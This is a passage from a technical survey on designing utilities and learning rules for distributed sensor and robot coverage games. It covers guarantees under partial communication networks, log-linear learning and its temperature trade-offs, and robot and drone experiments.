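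A hill or a failed relay may instead split the network into groups, with each sensor seeing only the choices made within its own group. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contributions then guarantee at least 1/(1 + g) under simple coverage, where g is the number of groups, and that no rule can guarantee more than 1/g. The sizes of the groups don't matter. A hundred sensors split into two groups have a guarantee of at least one third, whereas a hundred isolated sensors have a guarantee of 1%.

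### Computing a guarantee for any network

Singh and Brown extend the linear program for full information to any network by sorting the sensors into classes. Members of a class see the same sensors and are visible to the same sensors. Each cell then has a triple (a_j, x_j, b_j) for every class j instead of a single triple (a, x, b).

Let n_eq be the total number of sensors on the cell in the equilibrium, n_best the number in the best layout, and s_j the number in the equilibrium that class j can see. If class j uses the rule f_j, the program is:

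minimise μ, subject to w(n_best) + Σ λ_j · [a_j · f_j(s_j) − b_j · f_j(s_j + 1)] ≤ μ · w(n_eq) for every combination of triples.

The sum is over the classes. The unknowns are μ and the weights λ_j ≥ 0, and the guarantee is 1/μ. A cell's coverage depends on all the sensors there, but a sensor's payoff depends only on the ones whose choices it can see.

Two constraints are enough to reproduce the limit of one half from the example with P and Q. Q watches its private cell only in the best layout, so 1 − λ · f(1) ≤ 0, and therefore λ · f(1) ≥ 1. P watches the common cell in both layouts and Q watches it only in the equilibrium, so 1 + λ · f(1) ≤ μ, and therefore μ ≥ 2. If Q could see P, the second constraint would contain f(2) instead of f(1), and the designer could reduce f(2) to improve the guarantee.

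The program grows quickly with the number of classes, because each class of m sensors multiplies the number of constraints by 2m² + 2. Fifteen sensors produce 452 constraints if they share one class, but more than a billion if each has its own. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* lets blind sensors share a class even though they don't see each other, because f(1) is the only value of the rule they use. With seven blind and eight normal sensors, this reduces the number of constraints from about 2.1 million to 13,000.

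A designer can also use the program to find the best rules. Multiplying a sensor's utility by a positive number doesn't change its choices, so the designer can treat each product λ_j · f_j as a single unknown. Singh and Brown limit this search to networks of blind, isolated and normal sensors, where an equilibrium exists under every rule. In other networks, a rule might score well only because the games in which it would do badly have no equilibrium.

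### Does the designer need to know which links will fail?

Singh and Brown also used the program to test what happens when sensors keep using the best full-information rule after some of them go blind. They used 15 sensors and objectives of the form w(j) = j^d, where d = 0 is simple coverage and d = 1 means returns do not diminish. The old rule's guarantee stayed close to the best possible for the new network, however many sensors were blind. With two blind sensors, the gap between the two guarantees at low values of d closed as d rose, and with five the guarantees were indistinguishable. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* reports similar results for isolated sensors at d = 0.5.

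Marginal contributions had a better guarantee than the full-information rule at d = 0.25 and a worse one at d = 0.75. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contributions are optimal for simple coverage when at least one sensor is blind.

The robustness of the full-information rule is a numerical finding from running the program on each network, and there is no proof that the pattern holds for other objectives or networks. Objectives with a high d also lose less value when sensors crowd onto one cell. At d = 0.75, 15 sensors on one cell worth 1 obtain 15^0.75 = 7.6, about half of the 15 they would obtain on separate cells each worth 1. Under the detection objective with p = 0.5, they would obtain 1.0 on one cell and 7.5 on separate cells. A designer of a detection network should therefore run the program for that objective before relying on the full-information rule.

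The calculations also suggest that the best possible guarantee falls as more links fail, and that isolated sensors do more harm than blind ones. Singh and Brown leave a proof to future work. The proof would concern the worst game in each family, so it would not rule out cases like the running example, where removing one particular link raises the worst outcome from 11 to 19.

### Objectives with increasing returns

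When each extra sensor on a cell adds more than the one before, duplication can be useful. Suppose that, in the running example, two sensors on the same cell obtain three times its value. The layout (X, X) is then worth 30, compared with 19 for (Y, X). Sensors that ignore each other immediately choose (X, X), which is now the best layout.

Singh and Brown prove that ignoring the other sensors' choices gives the best possible guarantee for every objective of this kind, whatever the network. When w(1) = 1, that guarantee is n/w(n) of the best W, the same as equal sharing achieves under full information. Giving each sensor the full value of the cells it watches achieves this guarantee without communication.

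With increasing returns, the equilibrium achieves at least n/w(n) of the best possible W. To show this, let V be the sum of the full values of the sensors' chosen actions, counting a cell once for each sensor on it. Each sensor maximises its own part of V, so V is at least as high at the equilibrium as in the best layout. Together, j sensors on a cell obtain at least j times its value and at most j · w(n)/n times its value. W is therefore at least V at the equilibrium and at most V · w(n)/n in the best layout, which gives the bound.

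Singh and Brown show that communication failures do not affect the guarantee, but the guarantee can be low. It is 2/3 for two sensors with w(2) = 3 and can be much lower for larger groups. If a single sensor obtains nothing, as with the rovers' points that need three observers, no rule of this form can guarantee anything. Communication may still help on particular terrain, because sensors that see each other's choices can gather on the same cell.

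### Finding the fewest links a layout needs

If the terrain is known, a designer can work out which links matter. Collins and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest set of links needed to support a chosen equilibrium. It applies to simple coverage with marginal contributions and makes three assumptions:

- each sensor watches one cell at a time;
- the cells on any one sensor's list have different values;
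- some layout puts every sensor on a different cell, so no sensor is redundant.

The designer starts with an equilibrium of the full-information game in which every sensor would lose by moving alone. The algorithm then checks each pair of sensors. Sensor i needs to see sensor j's choice exactly when i could watch j's cell and that cell is worth more than i's own. Otherwise, sensor i would treat the better cell as free and move there.

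For (Y, X), the algorithm keeps only the link from sensor 2 to sensor 1. Sensor 1 is on Y but could watch X, which is worth more, so it needs the information that sensor 2 is already on X. Sensor 2 is already on its best cell and needs no information. This is the network in the table where (Y, X) is the only equilibrium.

Collins and colleagues prove that the chosen layout is always the only equilibrium of the reduced network. The layout is an equilibrium if and only if all the selected links are present, whatever other links exist. The selected links never form a loop, because each runs from a sensor on a more valuable cell to one on a less valuable cell.

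The result depends on which equilibrium the designer chooses. If the designer applies the algorithm to (X, Z), it keeps only the link from sensor 1 to sensor 2, which makes the poor layout the only equilibrium. Collins and colleagues suggest finding a starting equilibrium by letting the sensors choose in turn, which produces (X, Z) if sensor 1 goes first. A designer can avoid this by computing the best layout and using that as the starting point.

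Extra links can still reduce coverage by creating other equilibria. In one of Collins and colleagues' examples, four sensors cover cells worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 3, under both the minimal network and full information. Adding one link to the minimal network lets two sensors swap cells. A third sensor does not see one of them in its new cell and covers that cell too, which leaves the cell worth 0.6 uncovered. W falls to 2.4, or 80% of the best, so a network between the minimal and the full one can be worse than either.

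The algorithm took milliseconds on random problems with up to 1,000 sensors, each with 11 possible cells. But a planner that knows the terrain well enough to use the algorithm could assign the best layout directly, if it can reach the sensors. Collins and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to decide which links to reinforce or repair. A planner can also run it in advance for many possible equilibria to find which patterns of surviving links would still support good coverage.

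## Choosing a learning rule that reaches a good equilibrium

Under marginal contributions, the learning rule determines whether the sensors in the running example finish at 19 or 11. A rule that lets sensors accept only improvements can leave them at 11.

### Best responses in turn

In the simplest rule, the sensors take turns. On its turn, a sensor compares its actions while the others keep theirs fixed, and it switches if another action would raise its utility. In a potential game, every switch raises the potential, so the sensors eventually stop at an equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues note that picking the next sensor at random also leads to an equilibrium with probability 1.

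However, the order in which the sensors move can change the result. From an empty start, the sensors in the example stop at W = 11 if sensor 1 moves first and reach W = 19 if sensor 2 moves first.

One remedy is to repeat the process with random orders and keep the best layout. Each run in the example has an even chance of reaching 19, so at least one of five runs reaches it about 97% of the time. But someone has to compute W for each layout and tell the sensors which one to return to.

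### How many moves it takes

Gairing's polynomial local search (PLS) completeness result makes it unlikely that sensors taking turns will always finish in a polynomial number of moves, because every problem in PLS could then be solved efficiently.

The slow cases occur only when cell values differ by enormous factors. Under simple coverage with marginal contributions and whole-number cell values, every move raises W by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the total value of the cells. With 1,000 cells worth at most 100 each, that means at most 100,000 moves.

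A designer can also tell sensors to ignore gains smaller than some amount δ. Every move then raises W by at least δ, so the number of moves is at most the best W divided by δ. This weakens the guarantee only slightly. If each of n sensors may leave a gain of up to δ unused, Vetta's proof gives W(a\*) ≤ 2W(a) + nδ instead of W(a\*) ≤ 2W(a).

When each of n sensors watches one of m cells, taking turns is fast, because the sensors stop after at most n²m moves whatever the values are. There are at most nm different payoffs v_r · f(j), and we can replace each with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to at most nm for the highest. This doesn't change the sensors' moves, because each sensor only compares the payoffs of single cells. The potential is now a sum of n ranks, so it is at most n²m, and every move raises it by at least 1.

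This argument fails when a sensor chooses between one cell and a pair of others, because the sensor then has to add payoffs as well as rank them. It does extend to sensors that can watch any k cells from their own lists, for which Paccagnan and colleagues cite a limit of n²mk rounds. In their caching test, this limit is 50 million rounds, but the slowest run took 11.

### Moving at the same time

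Taking turns requires a way to decide whose turn it is. Without one, the sensors in the earlier example can alternate forever between (X, X) and (Y, Z).

Inertia removes this cycle. A sensor that could do better switches only with some probability, such as one half, and otherwise stays where it is. From (X, X), sensor 1 alone switches with a one-in-four chance, which leads to (Y, X), and sensor 2 alone switches with the same chance, which leads to (X, Z). From (Y, Z), a move by one sensor alone also leads to an equilibrium. The pair therefore settles after two rounds on average and is equally likely to finish at 19 or 11.

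Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, combine inertia with memory. For each of its actions, a sensor keeps the average utility that the action would have earned so far, given what the others actually did. After t rounds with average V, the next result U changes the average to

(t · V + U) / (t + 1).

The sensor then aims for the action with the highest average. It needs only one running average per action, whereas ordinary fictitious play requires it to track each of the other players separately. In a traffic example with 100 drivers and ten roads, a driver using ordinary fictitious play would have to consider 10^99 combinations of the others' choices.

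Memory helps in the running example. If the sensors start at (X, X) and move together without inertia, they go to (Y, Z) and then to (Y, X), where they stay. After two rounds, sensor 1's average for X is only 5, because sensor 2 was there half the time, so sensor 1 remains on Y.

But memory alone cannot make identical sensors spread out. Suppose two of them start on a cell worth 10 and can only move to a cell worth 9. Their averages are always equal, so they always make the same choice. With inertia, one of them eventually moves while the other stays.

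Marden and colleagues prove that joint strategy fictitious play with inertia settles at an equilibrium with probability 1 in any potential game where no sensor is ever indifferent between two actions. Simple coverage often breaks this condition, because a sensor's marginal contribution is zero on every cell that another sensor already watches. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the sensors reach, and if they start at (X, Z), they stay there.

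The convergence proof relies on rounds in which exactly one sensor moves. If 20 sensors would each gain by moving, and each moves with probability one half, such a round occurs about once in 52,000. Convergence is usually much faster, because the sensors can also settle after several have moved together. In the traffic simulation, the 100 drivers settled within the 200 simulated days.

Swenson et al. (2016) extend the result to a wider class of best-response rules with inertia. The extension also covers players who are unsure about the state of the world and can communicate only over a sparse network.

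### Log-linear learning

To leave (X, Z), one of the sensors has to accept a lower utility. Log-linear learning makes this possible by adding randomness to the choice. At each step, one randomly selected sensor looks at the utility of each of its actions while the others stay still. It then picks action a_i with probability

exp(U_i(a_i, a_−i)/T) / Σ exp(U_i(b, a_−i)/T), summed over the sensor's own actions b.

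The temperature T sets how random the sensor's choice is. When T is very high, the sensor chooses almost at random, and when T is close to zero, it almost always takes its best action. At (X, Z) with T = 2, sensor 1 has a utility of 10 for X and 9 for Y, so it picks Y about 38% of the time.

Lawrence Blume showed in 1993 that, in a potential game, this rule leads to a simple formula for the share of time spent in each layout. If the utilities are marginal contributions, the long-run probability of layout a is

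μ(a) = exp(W(a)/T) / Σ exp(W(a′)/T), summed over all layouts a′.

To see why, take two layouts a and a′ that differ only in sensor i's action. The rule selects sensor i with probability 1/n, and the denominator of its choice formula is the same in both layouts because the other sensors are in the same places. Moves from a to a′ therefore balance moves from a′ to a when

μ(a) · exp(U_i(a′)/T) = μ(a′) · exp(U_i(a)/T).

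This gives μ(a)/μ(a′) = exp([U_i(a) − U_i(a′)]/T). Sensor i's utility changes by the same amount as W, so probabilities proportional to exp(W/T) satisfy this equation for every pair of neighbouring layouts. Every layout can be reached from every other, so these are the only possible long-run probabilities.

The table shows the results for the running example. The last column gives the average number of updates the sensors need to reach (Y, X) from (X, Z).

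| T | Time at (Y, X), W = 19 | Time at (X, Z), W = 11 | Updates from (X, Z) to (Y, X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 13% | 6 |
| 2 | 96% | 2% | 6 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.03% | 8 |
| 0.2 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 300 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 44,000 |

A designer can also use the formula to choose T. Let K be the number of layouts and Δ the gap between the best W and the next-best value. The best layout has a probability of at least 95% if T is no higher than Δ / log(19(K − 1)). In the example, K is 4 and Δ is 8, so the limit is about 2. For ten sensors with four options each, the limit is about Δ/17. T also has to match the scale of the utilities, because giving each of n sensors W/n instead of its marginal contribution has the same effect as multiplying T by n.

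The sensors never stop changing positions under this rule, and they occasionally try something worse even in the best layout. A designer who wants a fixed layout can, after a while, switch to having the sensors take turns playing their best responses. In the example, if the switch comes after a long period at T = 2, the sensors end at (Y, X) about 97% of the time.

### The cost of a low temperature

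The running example is easy because a sensor loses only 1 by leaving (X, Z), while W is 8 higher at the optimum. Suppose X, Y and Z are instead worth 10, 5 and 4. The two equilibria then have W = 15 and W = 14, and a sensor must lose at least 4 to leave the worse one. At T = 0.4, the sensors spend 92% of their time at the better equilibrium in the long run. But if they start at the worse one, reaching the better one takes about 81,000 updates on average, or more than 22 hours at one update per second.

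Accuracy depends on the gap between the equilibria, and waiting time depends on the loss a sensor must accept to leave the worse one. The odds in favour of the better equilibrium are exp(1/T). Because the loss here is four times the gap, the waiting time grows roughly as exp(4/T), the fourth power of those odds.

*Logit dynamics* is another name for the same rule. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) proves that, in some potential games, the time to approach the long-run probabilities must grow exponentially with 1/T. But if every player has an action that is best whatever the others do, that time has an upper bound that does not depend on T. The communication-denied utility has this property, but its best actions put both sensors on X, so fast learning does not imply good coverage.

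A group can appear settled for a long time before it reaches the long-run probabilities, which researchers call metastability. At T = 0.1, the sensors in the running example stay at (X, Z) for about 22,000 updates before either moves, so an observer can infer little from recent stability about whether they have found the best layout. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) shows that this can happen even among a set of layouts when none of them is a strict local maximum of the potential. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) proves that, for a certain class of games, a group approaches its temporary pattern in polynomial time if T is not too low.

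Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first time limit that applies to potential games in general. They scale the potential to lie between 0 and 1 and ask when its expected value comes within ε of the maximum. For n sensors with A ≥ 4 actions each, it is enough to set T to max(ε/2, Δ) / log(4Aⁿ/ε) and wait for

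(25n²A⁵ / 16π²) · exp(4/T) · [log log Aⁿ + log(1/T) + 2 log(4/ε)]

updates. Earlier limits covered only special classes of games and grew exponentially with 1/ε. The new one grows only polynomially with 1/ε once ε is smaller than Δ. (The shorter version of the formula that Maddux and colleagues print leaves out a factor of 4 in the exponent.)

The limit is far too loose to predict running times. For ten sensors with four options each, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, it exceeds 10^300 updates, although a planner could check all of the roughly one million layouts. Maddux and colleagues leave open how close the limit is to the true worst case. Some exponential growth with the number of sensors is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a nearly optimal layout is NP-hard.

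If the sensors are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters, and a modified rule converges in time polynomial in n for a fixed number of actions. When each of these sensors watches one cell, every equilibrium under marginal contributions is already optimal, so it is enough for the sensors to take turns updating their choices. The modified rule is more useful for cameras that share a list of multi-cell views, like the two on the grid of rows and columns, which can get stuck at W = 4 instead of reaching 6.

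Sensors can also avoid a long wait by deciding in groups, one of the extensions in *Cooperative Control and Potential Games*. Two sensors that compare joint actions can move directly from (X, Z) to (Y, X), because this raises W from 11 to 19. But a group of k sensors with A actions each has to compare A^k combinations.

### Robots that can move only to nearby cells

A robot usually can't move directly to every cell on its list, but simply limiting log-linear learning to nearby cells can make the group favour the wrong layout. *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection* (Shamma, 2010) gives an example with two players who both receive the payoff in the table. Player 1 can choose any row, but Player 2 can move only one column at a time.

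| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Bottom | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The best layout is bottom left, worth 10, yet at low T the players spend nearly all their time at top right, worth 9, because it is harder to leave. At low T, the probability of choosing an action worth c less than the best available one is roughly exp(−c/T), so we can compare routes by adding up these losses. To leave top right, player 2 has to move to the middle, which loses 9. It must then choose left, worth 0, over right, worth 9, which loses another 9, for a total of 18. In the other direction, player 1 loses 10 by moving from bottom to top, and player 2 can then move right without further loss.

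Binary log-linear learning fixes this. The selected sensor picks one nearby cell at random and compares it only with its current cell, choosing between the two with probabilities proportional to exp(U_i/T). When player 2 is in the middle, it now sometimes compares middle with left. Both are worth 0, so moving left loses no utility. Leaving top right now requires a total utility loss of 9, while leaving bottom left still requires 10, so the rule selects the best layout.

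As T approaches zero, the rule guarantees that the group spends nearly all its time at a maximum of the potential, provided that each robot can reach every cell on its list through allowed moves and can reverse each move. The exact exp(W/T) formula also holds if a robot is as likely to test cell s from cell r as to test r from s. On a square grid, a designer can arrange this by having a robot test each neighbouring cell with probability 1/4. In a corner, which has only two neighbours, the robot then makes no test half the time.

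Ordinary log-linear learning needs the utility of every action at each step, while the binary version needs only two utilities. For the binary version without movement restrictions, Maddux and colleagues prove a time bound only eight times longer than the one for ordinary log-linear learning.

### Several sensors updating at once

Simultaneous updates can destroy the guarantee of log-linear learning. Suppose two sensors can each watch either of two cells worth 10, and both update at every step. When they are on the same cell, each prefers the other cell, and if both move, they are still together. When they are on different cells, both prefer to stay, and if both do, they remain apart. The probability of remaining together equals the probability of remaining apart, so in the long run the sensors spend exactly half their time together, at W = 10 instead of 20, whatever the value of T. If one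 sensor updated at a time with T = 2, they would be apart 99% of the time.

*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version in which a randomly selected group updates at each step. A simple way to form this group is to have each sensor update independently with a small probability. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, show that learning still maximises the potential in the long run if simultaneous updates become rare enough as T falls. In the example with two equal cells, any update probability below 1 is enough, but other games may need the probability to shrink with T. A lower probability slows learning because most sensors do not update in most rounds.

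### Sensors that know only their latest payoff

The rules so far require a sensor to work out an action's payoff before trying it. Payoff-based learning uses only the sensor's own past actions and the payoffs it received.

Shamma describes a payoff-based version of log-linear learning. Each sensor remembers a baseline action and the payoff it earned. In most rounds it repeats the baseline, but occasionally it tries a random action. It then adopts the new action as its baseline with probability exp(U_new/T) / (exp(U_new/T) + exp(U_old/T)), where U_new is the new payoff and U_old is the baseline payoff. If sensor 1 tries Y while sensor 2 stays on Z, sensor 1 earns 9, compared with a baseline payoff of 10. At T = 2 it adopts Y 38% of the time, as in the binary version.

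This works only if experiments rarely coincide. Suppose the sensors are at (Y, X), and sensor 1 tries X in the same round that sensor 2 tries Z. Sensor 1 receives 10, more than its baseline of 9, and may adopt X. Sensor 2 receives 1 and will probably return to X. If both happen, both sensors are on X, and sensor 1 has a remembered payoff of 10 for an action that now earns 0.

If each of 100 sensors experiments in 1% of rounds, then when one experiments, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 99 does too. Distant sensors don't affect a sensor's marginal contribution, so if only four others can ever watch the same cells, the chance of a relevant overlap falls to 4%. The comparison action therefore affects the learning rule as well. If experiments are rare enough, the group is again guaranteed to spend nearly all its time at a maximum of the potential as T approaches zero. But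 rare experiments make learning slow, and a robot has to travel to a cell to test it.

A designer who will accept any equilibrium can use simpler payoff-based rules. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) develops such rules for weakly acyclic games, a wider class than potential games. In a weakly acyclic game, from every layout, some series of single-player improvements leads to an equilibrium, though other series may cycle.

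Other payoff-based rules are designed to maximise the sum of the utilities in games that may have no potential function. One such rule assumes interdependence, meaning that every group of sensors can always be affected by the rest. This assumption often fails when sensing ranges are short, because sensors at opposite ends of an area don't affect each other. Paraskevas, Maity and Baras (2016), in *Distributed Energy-Aware Mobile Sensor Coverage*, avoid the assumption by having each sensor send its neighbours one bit indicating whether it is content. A sensor that receives a discontented bit from a neighbour starts exploring at random.

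A learning rule that uses one-bit messages has been proved to converge to an equilibrium, but the accompanying proof that the coverage game has a potential treats each sensor's gain as independent of where the others are. That is correct only if overlapping coverage counts in full for every sensor, which would remove the incentive to spread out. A designer could keep the one-bit messages and use a different utility.

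### Matching the learning rule to the utility

Log-linear learning maximises the potential, which equals W only for marginal contributions and other difference utilities. With equal shares, the learning rule can lead the sensors away from the best layout. In the earlier example with cells A and B, the equal-share potential is 15 when both sensors are on A and 14 when they are apart. Lowering T therefore makes the sensors more likely to settle together on A, where W is 10 instead of 14. Average coverage falls from about 12.2 at T = 2 to about 10.1 at T = 0.2.

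Gairing's rule has the same problem, since its potential is 10 + 4.18 = 14.18 when both sensors are on A. The table shows the final W for three utilities under simple coverage, with log-linear learning run at a temperature close to zero.

| Utility | Running example, taking turns | Running example, log-linear | Cells A and B, taking turns | Cells A and B, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 19 or 11 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
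| Equal share | 19 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Gairing's rule | 19 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

If there is enough time for log-linear learning, marginal contributions are the right choice, because the learning leads to the best layout in the long run on any terrain. Gairing's rule is better suited to sensors that take turns or play best responses with inertia.

Some designs, such as the network where only sensor 1 sees sensor 2, have no potential for log-linear learning to maximise. The exp(W/T) formula does not apply to them, but sensors that take turns can still reach an equilibrium, as they do in that network.

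## Tests on sensor networks and robots

Most guarantees for learning rules concern the long run, but a robot has to find a good position before its battery runs out. Researchers have therefore tested how sensors with designed utilities behave over limited periods. Two of the tests below used real robots and the others were simulations.

### Cameras that pay for processing images

The moving cameras of Zhu and Martinez receive equal shares minus a processing cost:

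U_i = Σ v_r / j_r − f_i, summed over the squares r in camera i's view.

The cost f_i is the area of the view, ½α(R² − r²), where α is the angle of view in radians and R and r are the farthest and nearest distances at which the camera can recognise an object. Each square of the grid has an area of 1, so widening a view to include one more square adds about 1 to f_i. This is worthwhile only if the camera's share of the square's value is more than 1, so a square that two cameras would share has to be worth more than 2.

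Without the cost, the game would have the potential given earlier for equal shares. A camera's cost depends only on its own view, so subtracting every camera's cost from that potential accounts for the rest of the change in its utility:

Φ = Σ v_r · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j_r) − Σ f_i.

Covered value counts each square only once, so Φ overstates it wherever views overlap. Suppose a view of four squares is worth 12 in total and costs 4 to process. One camera with this view receives 12 − 4 = 8. A second camera with the same view would receive 6 − 4 = 2, so it joins if its other options are worth less than 2. Φ then rises from 8 to 18 − 8 = 10, but covered value minus processing costs falls from 8 to 12 − 8 = 4.

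Zhu and Martinez recognise this problem and give two learning rules. Their synchronous rule leads to equilibria of the game with equal shares. Each camera stores its last two actions and their payoffs. It usually repeats the better one, but sometimes tries a random action it can reach in one move.

The asynchronous rule is meant to maximise the sum of the cameras' utilities, which equals the covered value minus all processing costs. When a camera compares two views, the rule subtracts the camera's shares on the squares it would gain and adds back its shares on the squares it would leave. As printed in 2010, this correction removes too much because it cancels the whole change in the camera's shares, so the cameras would compare views only by their processing cost.

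The correction is right only for squares that another camera also watches, because the newcomer's share there comes entirely from the others. In a square that no other camera watches, the newcomer's share is new coverage. If the designer limits the correction to shared squares, each comparison becomes the change in marginal contribution minus the change in processing cost. The designer could therefore use marginal contribution minus processing cost as the utility from the start.

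### Four robots and a row of obstacles

The 2010 paper by Zhu and Martinez contains proofs but no tests. *Payoff-based Inhomogeneous Partially Irrational Play for Potential Game Theoretic Cooperative Control* tests their synchronous rule on real robots and compares it with a modified rule called PIPIP.

The two rules differ in what a robot does when its latest payoff is lower than the one before. Under the original rule, it goes back to its earlier action unless it is exploring. Under PIPIP, it sometimes keeps the worse action, with probability

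(1 − ε) · κ · ε^Δ,

where ε is the probability of exploring, Δ is the drop in payoff and κ is a constant of at most 1/2. With the experiment's settings, ε = 0.15 and κ = 0.5, a robot accepts a drop of 0.1 about 35% of the time and a drop of 0.75 about 10% of the time. Payoffs are close to zero far from anything valuable, so drops there are small and a robot can easily wander around an obstacle. Near a valuable area, a bad move costs more and the robot usually reverses it.

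Four wheeled robots started in one corner of a 2.7 m by 1.8 m floor divided into 54 squares. Each robot sensed its own square and the four adjacent ones, and received an equal share of each square's value. The most valuable area, whose location the robots did not know, was near the opposite corner, behind a diagonal row of four obstacles.

After 700 steps under the original rule, three of the four robots had still not reached the valuable area. All four reached it under PIPIP. Raising ε to 0.3 did not solve the problem for the original rule, and under PIPIP it led one robot to leave the area again. The researchers show one run for each setting and say that several other trials gave similar results. They say they would need a much more thorough comparison to claim firmly that PIPIP is better.

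In another test, the researchers removed the obstacles and moved the valuable area 1.75 m over 400 steps. The robots followed it without any change to the rule, and the potential stayed about the same.

The experiment measures success by the potential instead of the covered value, on the grounds that repeated readings of a square improve accuracy. With the values used in the experiment, this choice can change which layout ranks higher. Suppose three robots stand side by side, with the middle one on the most valuable square, and the fourth stands next to the middle one. The potential is 10.5 and the covered value is 7.6. If the robots instead spread out so that no square is in two robots' range, both figures can be 9.0. The potential therefore ranks the crowded layout higher, although it covers less value. This ranking is reasonable if a second reading is worth half as much as the first, but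 it would be a mistake for a designer who only wants coverage.

The proof that PIPIP maximises the potential also requires the exploration probability to fall as t^(−1/(n(D + 1))), where t is the number of steps so far, n is the number of robots and D is the largest number of moves needed to get from one square to another. The researchers instead fixed the probability at 15% in the experiment. With four robots on a grid nine squares long, D is at least 8, so the required probability would still be at least 83% after 700 steps and would take more than 10^29 steps to fall to 15%. Another of the researchers' theorems covers fixed probabilities, but it guarantees a good result only as the probability approaches zero.

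An overhead camera located the robots, and a computer used these positions to work out their actions. A separate program kept a robot in place if its next move would cause a collision. The experiment therefore tested the learning rules on moving machines, but not the robots' ability to locate themselves or exchange messages.

### Covering a graph without messages

*Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems* (Yazıcıoğlu, Egerstedt and Shamma, 2015) presents a method in which agents exchange no messages. In the simulated test, agents move along the edges of a graph, one node at a time, and each covers its own node and the adjacent ones. W is the number of covered nodes, and an agent's utility is the number of nodes that it alone covers. This utility is the agent's marginal contribution to W, so the potential is W.

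An agent that stays in one place cannot calculate this utility. It detects other agents up to one edge away, but an agent two edges away may cover a node between them without being detected. The agent can check whether another agent covers that node by walking to it. If it detects no other agent within one edge of the node, no other agent covers the node.

To compare its current position with an adjacent one, an agent visits every node that it could cover from either position. For each position, it counts the nodes it could cover from there where it detected no other agent. It then chooses between the two positions with the same probabilities as in binary log-linear learning. The counts are correct only if nearby agents stay still during the walk, so agents must start these walks rarely.

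An agent that is not already walking starts a walk with probability ε^r at each step. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues prove that the agents spend nearly all their time at layouts with the highest W if ε is small enough and r is above a limit that depends on the graph. In their simulation, 13 agents started at the same node of a graph with 50 nodes and 78 edges. The limit for this graph was 4, but the researchers used r = 1.5 and ε = 0.015, so an agent that is not walking starts a walk about once every 540 steps. With r = 4, it would start one about once every 20 million steps, and most runs of 200,000 steps would contain no walks. The researchers note that a lower r can still work because distant agents do not disturb each other's counts.

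The agents covered an average of 49.7 of the 50 nodes between steps 150,000 and 200,000. In a second simulation with communication and ordinary binary log-linear learning, they covered an average of 49.76 between steps 7,500 and 10,000. The agents without messages therefore covered almost as many nodes but took much longer. If each step took ten seconds, 200,000 steps would last 23 days and 10,000 would last 28 hours. Each average comes from a single run.

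Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues also explain why their agents sometimes have to accept lower coverage. In one example, an agent can reach a node with many uncovered neighbours only by first moving to a node where the group covers less. Agents that accept only improvements never make this move, and their coverage can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible coverage. Vetta's guarantee of at least half the best coverage does not apply here, because its proof assumes that each sensor can switch directly to its action in the best layout.

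### Choosing where to measure

*A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks* tests the information-based utility described earlier, which rewards each sensor for the information its measurements add to those of the other sensors. The sensors use joint strategy fictitious play, usually with inertia.

One set of simulations uses a simplified weather model. Six or nine drones each choose one place to measure in their own part of an ocean region, and 93 fixed stations also provide data. The aim is to reduce uncertainty about the weather in a separate region 60 hours later. The researchers found the optimum by checking every combination. The game reached the optimum or came close to it within 20 rounds, and did better than a sequential greedy method in which each drone chooses once, taking earlier choices into account. When all the drones responded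 to each other's latest choices at the same time, they cycled through the same choices without settling.

In another simulation, three drones used only distance measurements to find a stationary target in a 40 m by 40 m area. They started at the same point, so after the first measurement they knew only that the target was somewhere on a circle around them. With the game, they flew off about 120 degrees apart. Under the sequential greedy method, the first two drones flew in opposite directions, which would have been best for two drones but not for three. When each drone ignored the others, they all flew in similar directions.

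The game took an average of 5.7 rounds per decision and stayed close to the optimum, whereas both greedy methods sometimes fell far short of it. In the game, the drones recalculated their information gains more often than under the greedy methods, but much less often than in an exhaustive search, which needed hundreds of calculations.

These results depend on the objective. Most methods came very close to the optimum when the aim was to reduce uncertainty about the whole weather system instead of one region. The game requires every drone to know what all the others have chosen and how all the measurements are correlated, so the researchers describe their method as distributed but not fully decentralised.

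*Efficient sensor network planning method using approximate potential game* reduces these demands by letting each sensor consider only some of the others. In one version, it considers those within two communication links. In another, it selects neighbours one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most information about the quantity of interest to what the sensor and its chosen neighbours already provide. The table shows results for three weather problems. With 15 sensors, there were too many combinations to find the optimum, so the last column gives percentages of the best value any method found.

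| Method | 9 sensors, first problem | 9 sensors, second problem | 15 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor ignores the others | 85.9% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| Sequential greedy | 88.2% | 96.6% | 93.5% |
| Game using all sensors' choices | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Game using sensors within two links | 88.7% | 96.9% | 91.2% |
| Game using the most informative sensors | 98.2% | 99.7% | 98.0% |

The game lost most of its advantage when each sensor considered only nearby sensors, because weather at distant places can be strongly correlated. With 15 sensors, this version did worse than sequential greedy. Choosing neighbours by the information they provide kept nearly all of the advantage. In the problems with nine sensors, it halved the number of other measurements that each sensor had to consider and made the calculation about eight times faster. But choosing these neighbours requires knowing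 the correlations in advance.

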